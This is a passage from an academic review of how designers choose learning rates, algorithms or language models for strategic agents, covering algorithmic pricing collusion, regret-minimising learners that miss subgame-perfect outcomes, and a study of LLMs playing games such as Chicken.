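Carissimo and colleagues conclude that equilibrium settings differ across designers and improve little or not at all on the single-round equilibrium. Their test directly shows only that shared settings are unstable. They infer from the best replies that an equilibrium mixes high and low rates, but do not compute that equilibrium or its travel costs.

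### Learning rates in pricing

The result is different for two firms that set prices. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, let each designer choose among 1,000 settings for a pricing Q-learner and simulated all one million pairs 40 times each. In the only equilibrium, both designers choose the same settings and prices are only slightly above the competitive level. The pairs that sustain very high prices all have unequal settings, and none of them is an equilibrium.

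Not every such model leads to competitive prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), designers choose a pretrained pricing program and a learning rate for later play. One equilibrium mixes learning rates of 0.3 and 0.5 and sustains collusion at around 40% on the study's index.

Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) prove their result in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, whereas the other papers rely on simulation. Two programs each choose between a high and a low price. Each earns 8 if both choose the high price and −1 if both choose the low price. If the prices differ, the cheaper firm earns 9 and the other −3. The low price is dominant, and each program gradually lowers its probability of charging the high price until it reaches zero. Learning rates affect only how long this takes, which matters to the firms because they care about discounted profits along the way.

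A firm can gain by moving to the dominant low price more slowly, because its rival's program then moves more slowly too. Charging the low price instead of the high one gains a firm 1 if its rival's price is high and 2 if it is low, so firm 2's program moves to the low price faster once firm 1's has done so. With a learning rate of 1, firm 2's probability of charging the high price falls at a rate of 0.55 while firm 1 still charges that price 90% of the time, and at a rate of 1 once firm 1 has stopped. Firm 2's program reacts only to firm 1's prices, not to its learning rate, which is hidden from it. If both firms start with a 90% probability of charging the high price and the discount rate is 1, firm 1's best reply to a learning rate of 1 is a learning rate of about 0.91.

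In such games, where prices are strategic complements, there can be an equilibrium with moderate learning rates. But if undercutting gains more against a high-price rival, a faster program slows its rival down. Each firm then always prefers to learn faster, and there is no equilibrium unless something caps the rate. Every pair of settings produces an outcome when the programs run, but the game between the people who choose the settings can still lack an equilibrium.

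### Learners that miss the subgame-perfect outcome

If learning programs always reached the subgame-perfect outcome, it would not matter whether an analyst ran them or used backward induction. Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues (2023), in *Game Manipulators*, found cases where they do not reach it. Two players, Row and Column, are about to play this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 14 | 9, 13 |
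| **Bottom** | 5, 6 | 10, 10 |

Before they play, Column makes Row a binding offer. Row can accept and pay Column 3, or decline, in which case Column pays Row 2 if Row plays Top. If Row accepts, the only equilibrium is (Bottom, Right), with payoffs of 7 and 13. If Row declines, the extra 2 makes Top dominant, Column replies with Left, and the payoffs are 6 and 12. By backward induction, Row accepts.

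Ramírez and colleagues simulated a standard regret-minimising rule that starts with equal weights on all strategies and raises the weights of those that earn more. They also solved the replicator dynamic, its continuous counterpart. Under both, Row learned to decline and play Top, and Column learned to reply with Left. The players ended up with 6 and 12.

At the start, Column's strategies are all equally likely, so declining and playing Top earns Row 8.5 on average, while accepting and playing Bottom earns 4.5. Row's program therefore soon stops accepting. From then on, Column's reply to acceptance has no effect on Column's payoff, so nothing moves Column's program towards Right. In the simulations, that reply stayed split between Left and Right. Accepting would be worth more than 6 to Row only if Column replied with Right more than 80% of the time.

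The result is a Nash equilibrium supported by a suboptimal reply on a branch that play no longer reaches, as in the entry game. The reply is left over from the early rounds, when the programs stopped learning about that branch, and no one planned it as a threat.

The offer costs more when an outsider makes it. The outsider expects to collect 3 but ends up paying 2, and would have done better by making no offer.

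In two other versions, the programs did reach the subgame-perfect outcome. In one, Row responds to the outsider by promising 2 to Column for playing Right after a refusal. Declining then gives Row 9, while accepting gives at most 7, so Row's choice no longer depends on the reply that the programs fail to learn. These simulations cover one small base game and start from equal weights, so they show that learners can miss the subgame-perfect outcome but not how often they do.

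### Choosing which model to field

The parameter can also be the program itself. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of a large language model as a move in a game between two deployers. In the study, ten models played five games against one another, with 300 runs for each pairing.

No model was best in every game. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score in output competition, 48.9 out of 100, but was among the weakest in Chicken, a game in which both players lose badly if neither gives way. Granite 4.1 3B, a much smaller model, did best in Chicken. Models from the same family could also behave very differently. The 8B version of Granite 4.1 refused to give way in 96% of Chicken rounds, while the 3B and 30B versions always gave way.

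A deployer never observes which model its rival has deployed. Mammadli and colleagues tested methods that pick a model each round and learn from the results. One of these, Thompson sampling, is a simple method that estimates each model's payoff and tries models in proportion to how likely they are to be best. It had the highest net gain (payoff minus the cost of running the model) in every game against fixed opponents. But it still fell short of the best single model, with 47.7 against 72.6 in output competition.

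In the tests against a fixed model, the rival model received no record of earlier rounds, so it could not react to the deployer's earlier hidden choices. When both sides used a selection method, each could adjust to the other through the results.

These payoffs are estimates, so any equilibrium computed from them depends on their accuracy. In the single-round matches, the share of differences between models that the tests could detect rose until about 150 runs per pairing, then levelled off. With fewer runs, a deviation may seem profitable only because of noise, and a profitable one may go unnoticed. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026), two people also each choose an AI delegate, and the payoff tables come from a regression's predictions. The equilibria are exact for the predicted payoffs, but hold for the delegates only as far as the predictions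 are accurate.
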